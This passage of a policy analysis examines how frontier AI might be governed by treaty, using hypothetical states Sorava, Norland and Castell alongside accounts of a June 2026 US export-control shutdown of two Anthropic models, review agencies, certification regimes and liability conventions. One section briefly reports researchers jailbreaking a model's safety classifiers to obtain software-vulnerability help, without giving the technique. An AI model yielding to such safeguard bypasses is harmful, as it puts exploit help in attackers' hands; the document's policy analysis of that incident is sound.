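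Chinese officials can also direct a company through party committees inside it or small state shareholdings that come with a board seat, or simply tell it what to do. In November 2020 regulators stopped a share sale of about $37 billion by the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. An order to DeepSeek not to publish a model would probably work at least as fast, and DeepSeek would be unlikely to sue.

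China could therefore make a more convincing promise than the United States that a named company will not publish a named model. Its claim to be enforcing a general rule would be harder to believe. American models have long been officially unavailable in China, but the authorities tolerated researchers using them through foreign proxies. Recently the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. In both periods, enforcement depended on what officials wanted. Local governments may also weaken enforcement by protecting a laboratory that brings jobs and prestige, as some protected polluting factories until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

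An American promise would have a different weakness, because it would depend on Congress and the courts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has a settled system for governing frontier AI as a security matter.

Beijing also has good reasons not to restrict open weights. Chinese laboratories gain users around the world by offering free models to people who might otherwise pay American companies. China would want something valuable in return for restricting them, such as matching American limits or access to chips. Recipient states might object too. Sorava can now download capable Chinese models for free, which gives it a fallback if Castell raises its price. If China promised to stop publishing weights, that would reduce the risk of those models being misused, but it would leave Sorava more dependent on Norland.

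### How a legal promise comes undone

A promise that rests on national law lasts only as long as the law exists and the government is willing to enforce it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A statute is harder to remove, but Congress can repeal it, and American courts will apply a later statute over an earlier treaty.

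A new government can also leave a law in place and ignore it. In 2024 Congress, with large majorities in both parties, required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times while his officials arranged a sale. The company therefore did not have to meet the deadline Congress had set.

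Courts could weaken disclosure rules too. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content, finding that those parts probably compelled speech. AI companies could challenge SB 53 on the same grounds, though reports about accidents and security are more factual than opinions about hate speech.

The most direct threat to the state laws is federal preemption. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A foreign government would benefit if a strong federal law replaced them, because it could then deal with one regulator that answers to the government that signed the treaty. Anthropic's draft would replace three laws that states can strengthen with one that only Congress can strengthen.

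Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, is harder for outsiders to see. Frontier AI has few companies, and most of the experts work for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects that without licensing standards, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes waiting periods before officials can move between government and industry, panels that include outsiders, and technical staff inside the regulator. These measures would help, but they cost money, and companies can pay good engineers far more than a ministry can.

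The best protection against all of this would be a government that wanted the law for its own reasons. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their November sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes ways for governments to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their approach regulates how companies build and release models, which a licence can govern step by step. It would suit a measures clause because an auditor can check whether a company followed a procedure even when nobody can prove that a model is safe.

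The argument about incentives is plausible for two governments that fear the same accident and can watch each other. It is less reassuring for Sorava, which has no frontier laboratory and so no comparable restraint to withdraw if Norland loses interest. Sorava should write its own protection into the treaty. An annex could include Norland's licensing act and require Norland to give a year's notice of any change that weakens it. If Norland repealed the act or stopped enforcing it, Sorava's limit on training would lapse automatically, without a tribunal first having to assign fault.

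## Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown of two AI models

A home state can cut off foreign users without a special law on frontier AI. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

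### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally puts an item on a public list, and exporters apply for licences, which the State, Defense and Energy departments help review. BIS can also privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction, by sending it an "is informed" letter. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

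Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's home country, even if it never leaves the United States. An engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a visiting Canadian colleague has exported it to Canada. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the rule.

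Hosted access fits this rule poorly because the user gets only answers, not the weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under export controls, but it had not become law by June.

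Sending a copy of the weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open weights have not been subject to any export restrictions. The June order therefore restricted the only form of release that a company can reverse.

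### When Anthropic chose the users

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so Anthropic kept it from the public and offered it to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Governments wanted the model for the same ability. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to Britain and then negotiated with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The article is inconsistent about whether ENISA had begun using the model by June, but it lists NATO among the users who later lost access.

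Anthropic was never completely free to choose who could use Mythos. The White House opposed wider civilian access while the National Security Agency kept using the model, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). American officials also worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too close to China, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Still, at this stage a foreign government that wanted the model mainly had to persuade Anthropic.

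### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards, so that it would identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about it. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

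At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before providing either model abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no technical details.

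Anthropic disabled both models that day. Its older models kept running, so customers lost the best service but not all service.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested the one working exploit in Amazon's report and found that eight other models could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the exploit added little to what other models could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Commerce has published no tests of its own.

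The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what had changed:

- **A new classifier:** It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.
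- **Early access:** The US government can test important new models and their safeguards before release.
- **Warnings:** Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- **Research:** Anthropic will provide staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **A common standard:** Anthropic will help to write voluntary security rules for the industry.

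Anthropic made these commitments only to the US government. Foreign customers regained access to a slightly more restrictive product, on terms their governments had no part in negotiating. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the US government, although it no longer needed a licence.

### Whether the order was legal

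Lutnick relied on two provisions. One section of the 2018 act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis at least plausible. The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but a control on them would apply only to employees who handle them. The model's answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution.

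Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and BIS has said that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

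The comparison is persuasive for a foreigner inside the United States. It is weaker for a user abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. A better argument for that user is BIS's advice that remote use of software is a service.

The order's breadth is the hardest thing to defend. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered citizens of every country, including close allies. The risk that a Chinese agent could use a British account justifies checking customers more carefully, but it doesn't justify cutting off the British government.

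Commerce may also have skipped a required step. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controls on emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the same review as licences (reported by S&P Global, 2026). This explains why Commerce used a letter, but not why it could impose an interim control without public notice.

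Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political significance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February.

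Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court ruled on the order, so Commerce can use the same theory again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they avoid the government's voluntary review process. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners the government had approved.

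The critics have the better reading of the existing rules on hosted access, but that gives a recipient state little protection. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, before a court could have reviewed it, and Congress could remove the critics' main objection by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

### What allied governments did

The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for safety. Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the European Commission objected that security measures should not discriminate against trusted partners. The Commission then opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant access by itself.

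Many politicians called for Europe to build its own models. French leaders wanted more support for Mistral, the only serious European contender. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Some experts thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, The Decoder reported.

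On 3 June, before the shutdown, the European Commission published the EU's largest plan for reducing its dependence. The plan aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and envisages about €422 billion of investment, but the Commission had not settled who would pay, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet the plan's strong standard for European control. The United States and China together have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, so European governments could not quickly replace what they had lost.

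Some customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models instead, as Brazil turned to West Germany after the 1974 halt in enrichment contracts. An order meant to contain a dangerous capability would then push users towards models that nobody can switch off, which would work against the aims of an AI treaty.

### Forbidding a service and compelling one

Lutnick stopped the service with one letter, but he could not have sent a similar letter ordering Anthropic to stay in Britain if the company had chosen to leave.

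The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing to such a power in American law. It lets the president require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before its other orders. The act protects the company if this delays other customers' orders. But the company may refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual price and terms, or if the order is for something the company does not supply.

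In principle the act could help foreigners. It defines national defence to include critical infrastructure assistance to other countries, so a president might use it to keep an AI service running for a foreign power grid or, on a broader reading, for foreign hospitals. But the foreign government could not demand this, and Congress must periodically renew the act. The penalties are also much lighter than those for breaking export rules. An executive who wilfully ignores a priority order risks a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, while a criminal export violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

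Presidents have used the act to keep a private service going. In January 2001 Bill Clinton ordered natural gas suppliers, who feared they would not be paid, to continue selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy. George W. Bush briefly extended the order. Sorava would need something similar from Norland, except that in the 2001 case the customers were American and the order lasted about three weeks.

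In a shortage, a government is more likely to use this power against foreign customers. In April 2020 the Trump administration invoked the act to get more face masks from the American manufacturer 3M and asked the company to stop exporting them to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected publicly, and its resistance led to a deal with the administration that let the exports continue.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 nearly tested whether the government could compel an AI company to supply its models. The Pentagon wanted to use the Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. If he had done so, a court would probably have had to decide whether Claude without those restrictions was something Anthropic already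 supplied. The government could argue that it was the same model under a different contract. Anthropic could reply that it had never sold the model on such terms, and its argument would be stronger if the Pentagon also wanted the model retrained.

The question never reached a court because the Pentagon chose to exclude the company instead. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Hegseth announced that firms using its models could no longer do business with the department. Anthropic sued in California and Washington. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, so its choice does not prove that compulsion would have failed. But the Pentagon had a far stronger claim under a defence statute than any foreign hospital would have, and it still chose to exclude the company rather than compel it.

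A government can use some of its power to forbid as leverage in bargaining with a company. Anthropic promised the US government early access and research help after losing its best product for more than two weeks. Norland could likewise let Castell export only if it serves Sorava. This would work while Castell wanted to sell abroad, but it would not bind a company that had decided to leave foreign markets or had run out of computing power.

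### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes a middle course. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an independent agency for AI security, built around Commerce's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agency would work as follows:

1. It reviews each frontier model for 30 days before release, largely in parallel with the developer's own safety tests. Outside evaluators check the findings, which the agency puts in writing.
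2. If someone reports an acute threat after release, the agency has 72 hours to check that claim against what it already knows about the model.
3. It can then issue a temporary order, but it must publish a written determination within 30 days.
4. The government has to prove its case, courts can review the order, and the order lapses if the agency misses a deadline.

Rasser also matches the remedy to the danger.

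| Finding | Remedy | Likely effect on a foreign customer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring | More blocked requests |
| Moderate help to attackers | Narrower access and more logging | Some users or functions lost |
| Dangerous capability with weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them | Service suspended for many users |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order and classified review | Possible complete cutoff |

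This would make foreign access more dependable by making careless or vindictive orders harder to issue. If the agency had existed in June and accepted Anthropic's account, it would probably have required a patch and left Fable 5 running. If it had agreed with Sacks instead, it could have suspended the model for about a month, longer than the actual shutdown, without missing a deadline.

The deadlines could also weaken restraint. The center has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, while the proposals Rasser cites would give it $84 million to $100 million a year. If Congress created the agency without that money, an overworked team could miss a deadline and let a justified restriction lapse.

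Rasser wants governments to recognise each other's security evaluations, which would give allies a reason to join. Companies would avoid duplicate tests, and partners would learn more about American models. But partners would not get a vote on emergency orders, and Rasser treats aligning export controls as a distant goal. Rasser suggests starting with a network of ten governments. A country without its own testing institute, such as Sorava, would probably remain outside it.

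The agency would also have no power to make a company sell. Sorava would still need a separate promise of supply and a rule that protects its users when an emergency order arrives. Lutnick's second letter, which exempted named institutions and their foreign staff, offers a model for that rule. Before any crisis, Norland could list Soravan hospitals and schools in the treaty, and Castell could verify their accounts. An emergency order could then restrict dangerous functions for those institutions, or move them to an older model, without shutting them out.

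## Certifying national regimes instead of companies

With Rasser's agency, foreign governments would have to rely on an American regulator's account of its own work. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would audit that regulator and publish whether it passed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to do this. IAIO members would restrict AI trade with any country that failed the audit. The proposal doesn't cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

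### From an international standard to a company

For Norland and Castell, the strictest version would work like this:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards with the help of national regulators. These might require each country to license training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, companies that use a lot of computing power for training, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Norland writes the standards into its own law. Castell now needs a licence, and Norlandic data centres may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
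3. IAIO auditors check Norland's law and its regulator's ability to enforce it. They do not inspect Castell.
4. If Norland fails, other members ban imports of products whose supply chains include Norlandic AI. They also stop selling Norland advanced chips.
5. Each member must have these bans in its own law to keep its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common problem in treaties, that every government would rather leave punishment to someone else. The bans would apply by default, so a government that wanted to spare Norland would have to get the rules changed. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, others could follow, one after another.

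The main argument for certifying states instead of companies is secrecy. Inspectors who knew enough about a frontier laboratory to judge its safety would also learn how to build its models, and their home governments might want that knowledge. A national regulator keeps the knowledge inside the country and can also act faster than the IAEA, which has to refer violations to the UN Security Council.

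The IAIO would still have to know how efficient training has become to set a sensible computing threshold, and companies hide their best methods. Trager and colleagues argue that a regulator can estimate efficiency from the computation a model used and its test scores. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining it, though they concede that this might persuade fewer governments.

Sorava could not easily afford a regulator of its own. The IAIO could monitor Soravan companies on its behalf and leave any penalties to Sorava's courts.

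### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but national regulators can. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators against ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its regulator falls short.

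In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, while American airlines could still expand on the same routes. Mexico changed its aviation law, strengthened its regulator and regained the top rating in September 2023. The FAA had faulted the regulator, not the airlines, but the airlines lost business and so had good reason to press their government for reform. Castell would have the same reason to want a competent regulator in Norland.

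Trager and colleagues also point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that the audits work, because ICAO made them mandatory only in 1999, after jets, radar and better training had already made flying much safer.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, issues 40 recommendations on keeping criminal money out of banks. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious gaps can go on the "grey list", which means it has promised to fix them by agreed deadlines under closer monitoring, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025). FATF puts the worst cases on the "black list" and asks other countries to apply tougher checks or countermeasures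 to them.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on its black list in its update of 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It removed Bulgaria, Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from its grey list the same day. Prickett (2026) reported in *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC off* that these four countries had strengthened their rules on financial crime.

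The lists seem to change national law. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. Morse attributes this to international banks moving money out of listed countries. Banks in those countries then lobbied for new laws, according to UCLA's summary of Morse's later book.

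Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, dispute the first part of this. With fuller data, they found no effect of listing on bank flows. Banks can consult many other lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from a grey-listing. Governments may have changed their laws because they expected a punishment that mostly never came. An AI certifier could benefit from the same fear, but relying on a penalty that governments impose themselves, such as an export ban, would be safer.

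Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But nearly 70% of the jurisdictions FATF assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. Norland could likewise copy a model licensing act but hire only three inspectors to enforce it.

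Trager and colleagues would therefore have the IAIO assess results as well as statutes. It could also track who owns AI chips and compare this with what national regulators report. Both ideas are sensible, but FATF has assessed results for more than a decade and still finds these failures. Results will also be harder to measure in AI. A financial regulator can count convictions and seized assets, but the absence of an AI catastrophe could reflect either good regulation or luck.

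### Withholding chips

An import ban does little to a country that exports no AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a penalty that would affect countries that want to build it. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant. Castell needs these chips to train a frontier model, and it could not import them unless Norland regulated it properly.

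Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot live off a stockpile for long. Their supply chain also depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield would build the agreement in stages:

- **Registry:** Each chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
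- **Chain of custody:** If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors make random checks.
- **Hardware:** New chips can prove where they are, or stop working without regular approval.
- **Exclusion:** Members withhold chips from states outside the scheme.

Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide countries into haves and have-nots as the NPT did, and that it might antagonise China. Belfield replies that American export controls already do this, without offering China a way to regain access by proving that it regulates well. This is a fair point about China, but Belfield's view that smuggling was fairly small looks weaker now, because Horowitz and Kahn described it as large-scale a year later.

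The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights also tied chip access to a buyer's country. It sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A country's group did not depend mainly on the quality of its AI regulation.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines chip controls with a promise of benefits. Member states would regulate their own frontier companies to a common standard, share the gains from AI, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. International experts and other members would assess each country, as in FATF. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. Companies would answer only to their national regulators.

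The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It also denies AI chips to non-members, but it would give international inspectors access to every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips instead of leaving monitoring to national regulators. The inspectors would catch more violations than an auditor of regulators could, but this approach would give up the secrecy that certification is meant to protect.

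### If the United States failed its audit

Mexico could not afford to lose the American aviation market. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, though, its other members would have to give up most of the world's best AI, and many would rather leave the IAIO.

FATF's record on powerful countries is discouraging. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF never grey-listed the country. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, FATF had listed 87 countries in total by mid-2025, and the only three then on the list from the Global North were Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands.

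Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also argue that the great powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous systems from smaller actors. In a shorter summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack add that a few major players could begin without waiting for everyone. All this makes Washington more likely to join, but it does not make the IAIO more likely to deny the US certification, and a reserved board seat might make a denial less likely.

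Allies have some leverage over the United States. O'Keefe notes that a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and that a Taiwanese company makes 90% of advanced AI chips. In theory, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could withhold these machines and chips from the United States if it were uncertified. But Taiwan would be very unlikely to try, because it depends on American support against China. O'Keefe also expects governments to be tempted to go easy on their own leading companies for security reasons.

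Other countries could still act alone. Most had trusted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, although the agency had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety work. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, Europe followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. China and Europe did not need an international body to rule that the FAA had failed. Airlines had other aircraft to fly, but a country that runs its hospitals on a single American AI model might have no substitute.

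Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. If China were excluded, members would refuse Chinese AI however well Beijing regulated it. O'Keefe concedes that if China also learned to make its own advanced chips, Chips for Peace would be seriously weaker unless China joined.

### Flags of convenience

A company could also respond to strict rules by moving to a lenient country. Shipowners have done this for a century by registering ships in countries with which they have no other connection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. Countries that offer these "flags of convenience" earn fees from shipowners, so they have a reason not to be too strict.

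The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits countries' enforcement of its shipping rules. It cannot punish countries that fall short, but ports can penalize their ships. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. They now rank flags, the countries where ships are registered, by how often their ships are detained, and ships with low-ranked flags can expect more inspections. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have earned good rankings, because a flag that causes delays in port is bad for business.

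Some shipowners still escape oversight. Since 2022, old tankers carrying Russian oil in defiance of sanctions have moved to obscure registries, and some have flown the flags of countries that never registered them.

Belfield calls the AI equivalent a "compute haven". If Castell moved to one, certified countries would stop buying its services and chipmakers would stop supplying it. Data centres and power stations are also much harder to move than a ship's registration. This answer is convincing for a company that needs foreign customers and new chips every year, but it fails for a government-funded laboratory or one that gives its weights away, because people can download weights without going through a border check.

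### Products that hide their AI

The import ban depends on customs officers being able to tell which AI was used to make a product. Suppose an uncertified model designs a water pump and writes the software that controls it. The finished pump looks like any other, and the manufacturer may not know which model its subcontractor used.

Trager and colleagues compare this with timber. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies every company that handles its wood, because nobody can tell a responsibly cut plank from any other by looking at it. Trager and colleagues note that similar records can follow digital files, and that existing techniques can mark who owns a file and show whether anyone has altered it. This could work for a model that one company sells to another, but it would not work well for a model's output, since an engineer can remove the mark by retyping a design or rewriting the code.

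The tracing problem could also make the ban harder to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization panels may ask how much a restriction contributes to its goal and whether a milder one would work. Trager and colleagues expect the ban to pass if it reduces risk effectively. A ban that misses most of the forbidden products would have trouble meeting that condition. Members would do better to ban only products that contain an uncertified model and hosted access to such models, because in those cases a seller can name the model and an inspector can check.

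### What Sorava would get from Norland's certificate

Certification mainly helps with the first of Norland's three problems, its inability to promise how Castell will behave. Norland could show Sorava an outside audit of its regulator, so Sorava would no longer have to judge Norland's licensing law for itself. Norland would also face consequences if its standards slipped. But certification would not stop Castell from publishing a restricted model.

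Certifying national regimes would not limit Castell's price either. The IAIO's standards would concern safety, and a company can meet all of them while charging ten times as much. O'Keefe comes closest to addressing this by requiring the countries that gain most from AI to contribute to programmes for the others. The programmes might offer subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. But O'Keefe leaves the amounts open, and the duty would fall on governments, so Norland would still have to pay Castell or compel it to serve Sorava.

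Delivery could even become less certain, because Sorava would need its own certificate to import chips and models. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, so Norland could still refuse to export to Sorava.

Adding delivery to the standards would not solve this, because the penalty would hurt the country that was owed the service. If Castell cut back its service to Sorava and the IAIO withdrew Norland's certificate, Sorava would have to ban Castell's AI, and its hospitals would lose whatever service they had left. A penalty for failed delivery has to cost Norland or Castell money while the service keeps running.

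## Treaty duties placed directly on companies

A treaty could make Castell itself pay when its service to Sorava fails. Governments have tried this in two ways. The conventions on nuclear accidents and oil spills make the company that runs the reactor or owns the tanker liable for the damage. In deep-seabed mining, a company signs a contract with an international body and may have to answer to an international court.

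### Whether a treaty can bind a company

States can agree that a treaty will bind a company. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, advised that a treaty could give individuals rights and duties enforceable in national courts, if the governments that made it intended this. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international court, convicted the newspaper company Akhbar Beirut of contempt for publishing information about confidential witnesses and fined it €6,000.

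Companies normally have no part in making a treaty, but national laws also bind them without their consent. The lack of an international court that can hear cases against them is a more serious problem. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and the governments that founded the International Criminal Court in 1998 considered giving it power over companies but decided against it. National courts can fill the gap only while national law lets them. For about three decades, foreigners used an American law, the Alien Tort Statute, to bring human rights cases in US courts over violations of international law. Daugirdas writes in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that a 2013 Supreme Court decision effectively ended these cases.

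Scholars disagree about how far international law already binds companies. Steven Ratner argued in 2001 that companies can have human rights duties of their own, which vary with their ties to governments and to the people they affect. Carlos Vázquez replied in 2005 that most of these rules oblige states to regulate companies rather than binding companies directly. In his view, companies have direct duties mainly where an international body can apply them, and states resist creating such bodies because they would lose control over enforcement. José Alvarez warned in 2011 against calling companies "subjects" of international law, because the label could help them claim more rights. He preferred to ask which particular rules apply to them.

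Vázquez's test is the most useful one for Sorava. A treaty article that begins "the developer shall" is worth little unless somebody can enforce it against Castell.

### Reactors and tankers

Under the nuclear liability conventions, the operator of a plant must pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. Victims cannot sue the firm that built the reactor. In return, national law may cap what the operator owes, and the operator must carry insurance or other security up to the cap. Shipowners have a similar duty under a convention on oil spills, which governments drew up after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England in 1967.

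Several of the caps are in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40.

| Convention | Who is liable | Cap for one accident | Further money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1963 (nuclear) | Plant operator | Set by national law, at least $5 million at the 1963 gold value | The plant's home state covers any shortfall in insurance, up to the cap |
| Vienna, as revised in 1997 | Plant operator | At least 300 million SDRs ($420 million), part of which may be public money | The same |
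| Paris, as revised in 2004 (nuclear) | Plant operator | At least €700 million | A linked convention raises the total to €1.5 billion with public money |
| Civil Liability, 1992 (oil) | Shipowner | 4.51 to 89.77 million SDRs ($6 million to $126 million), depending on the ship's size | Funds paid for by oil importers raise the total to 203 million SDRs, or 750 million in some countries |

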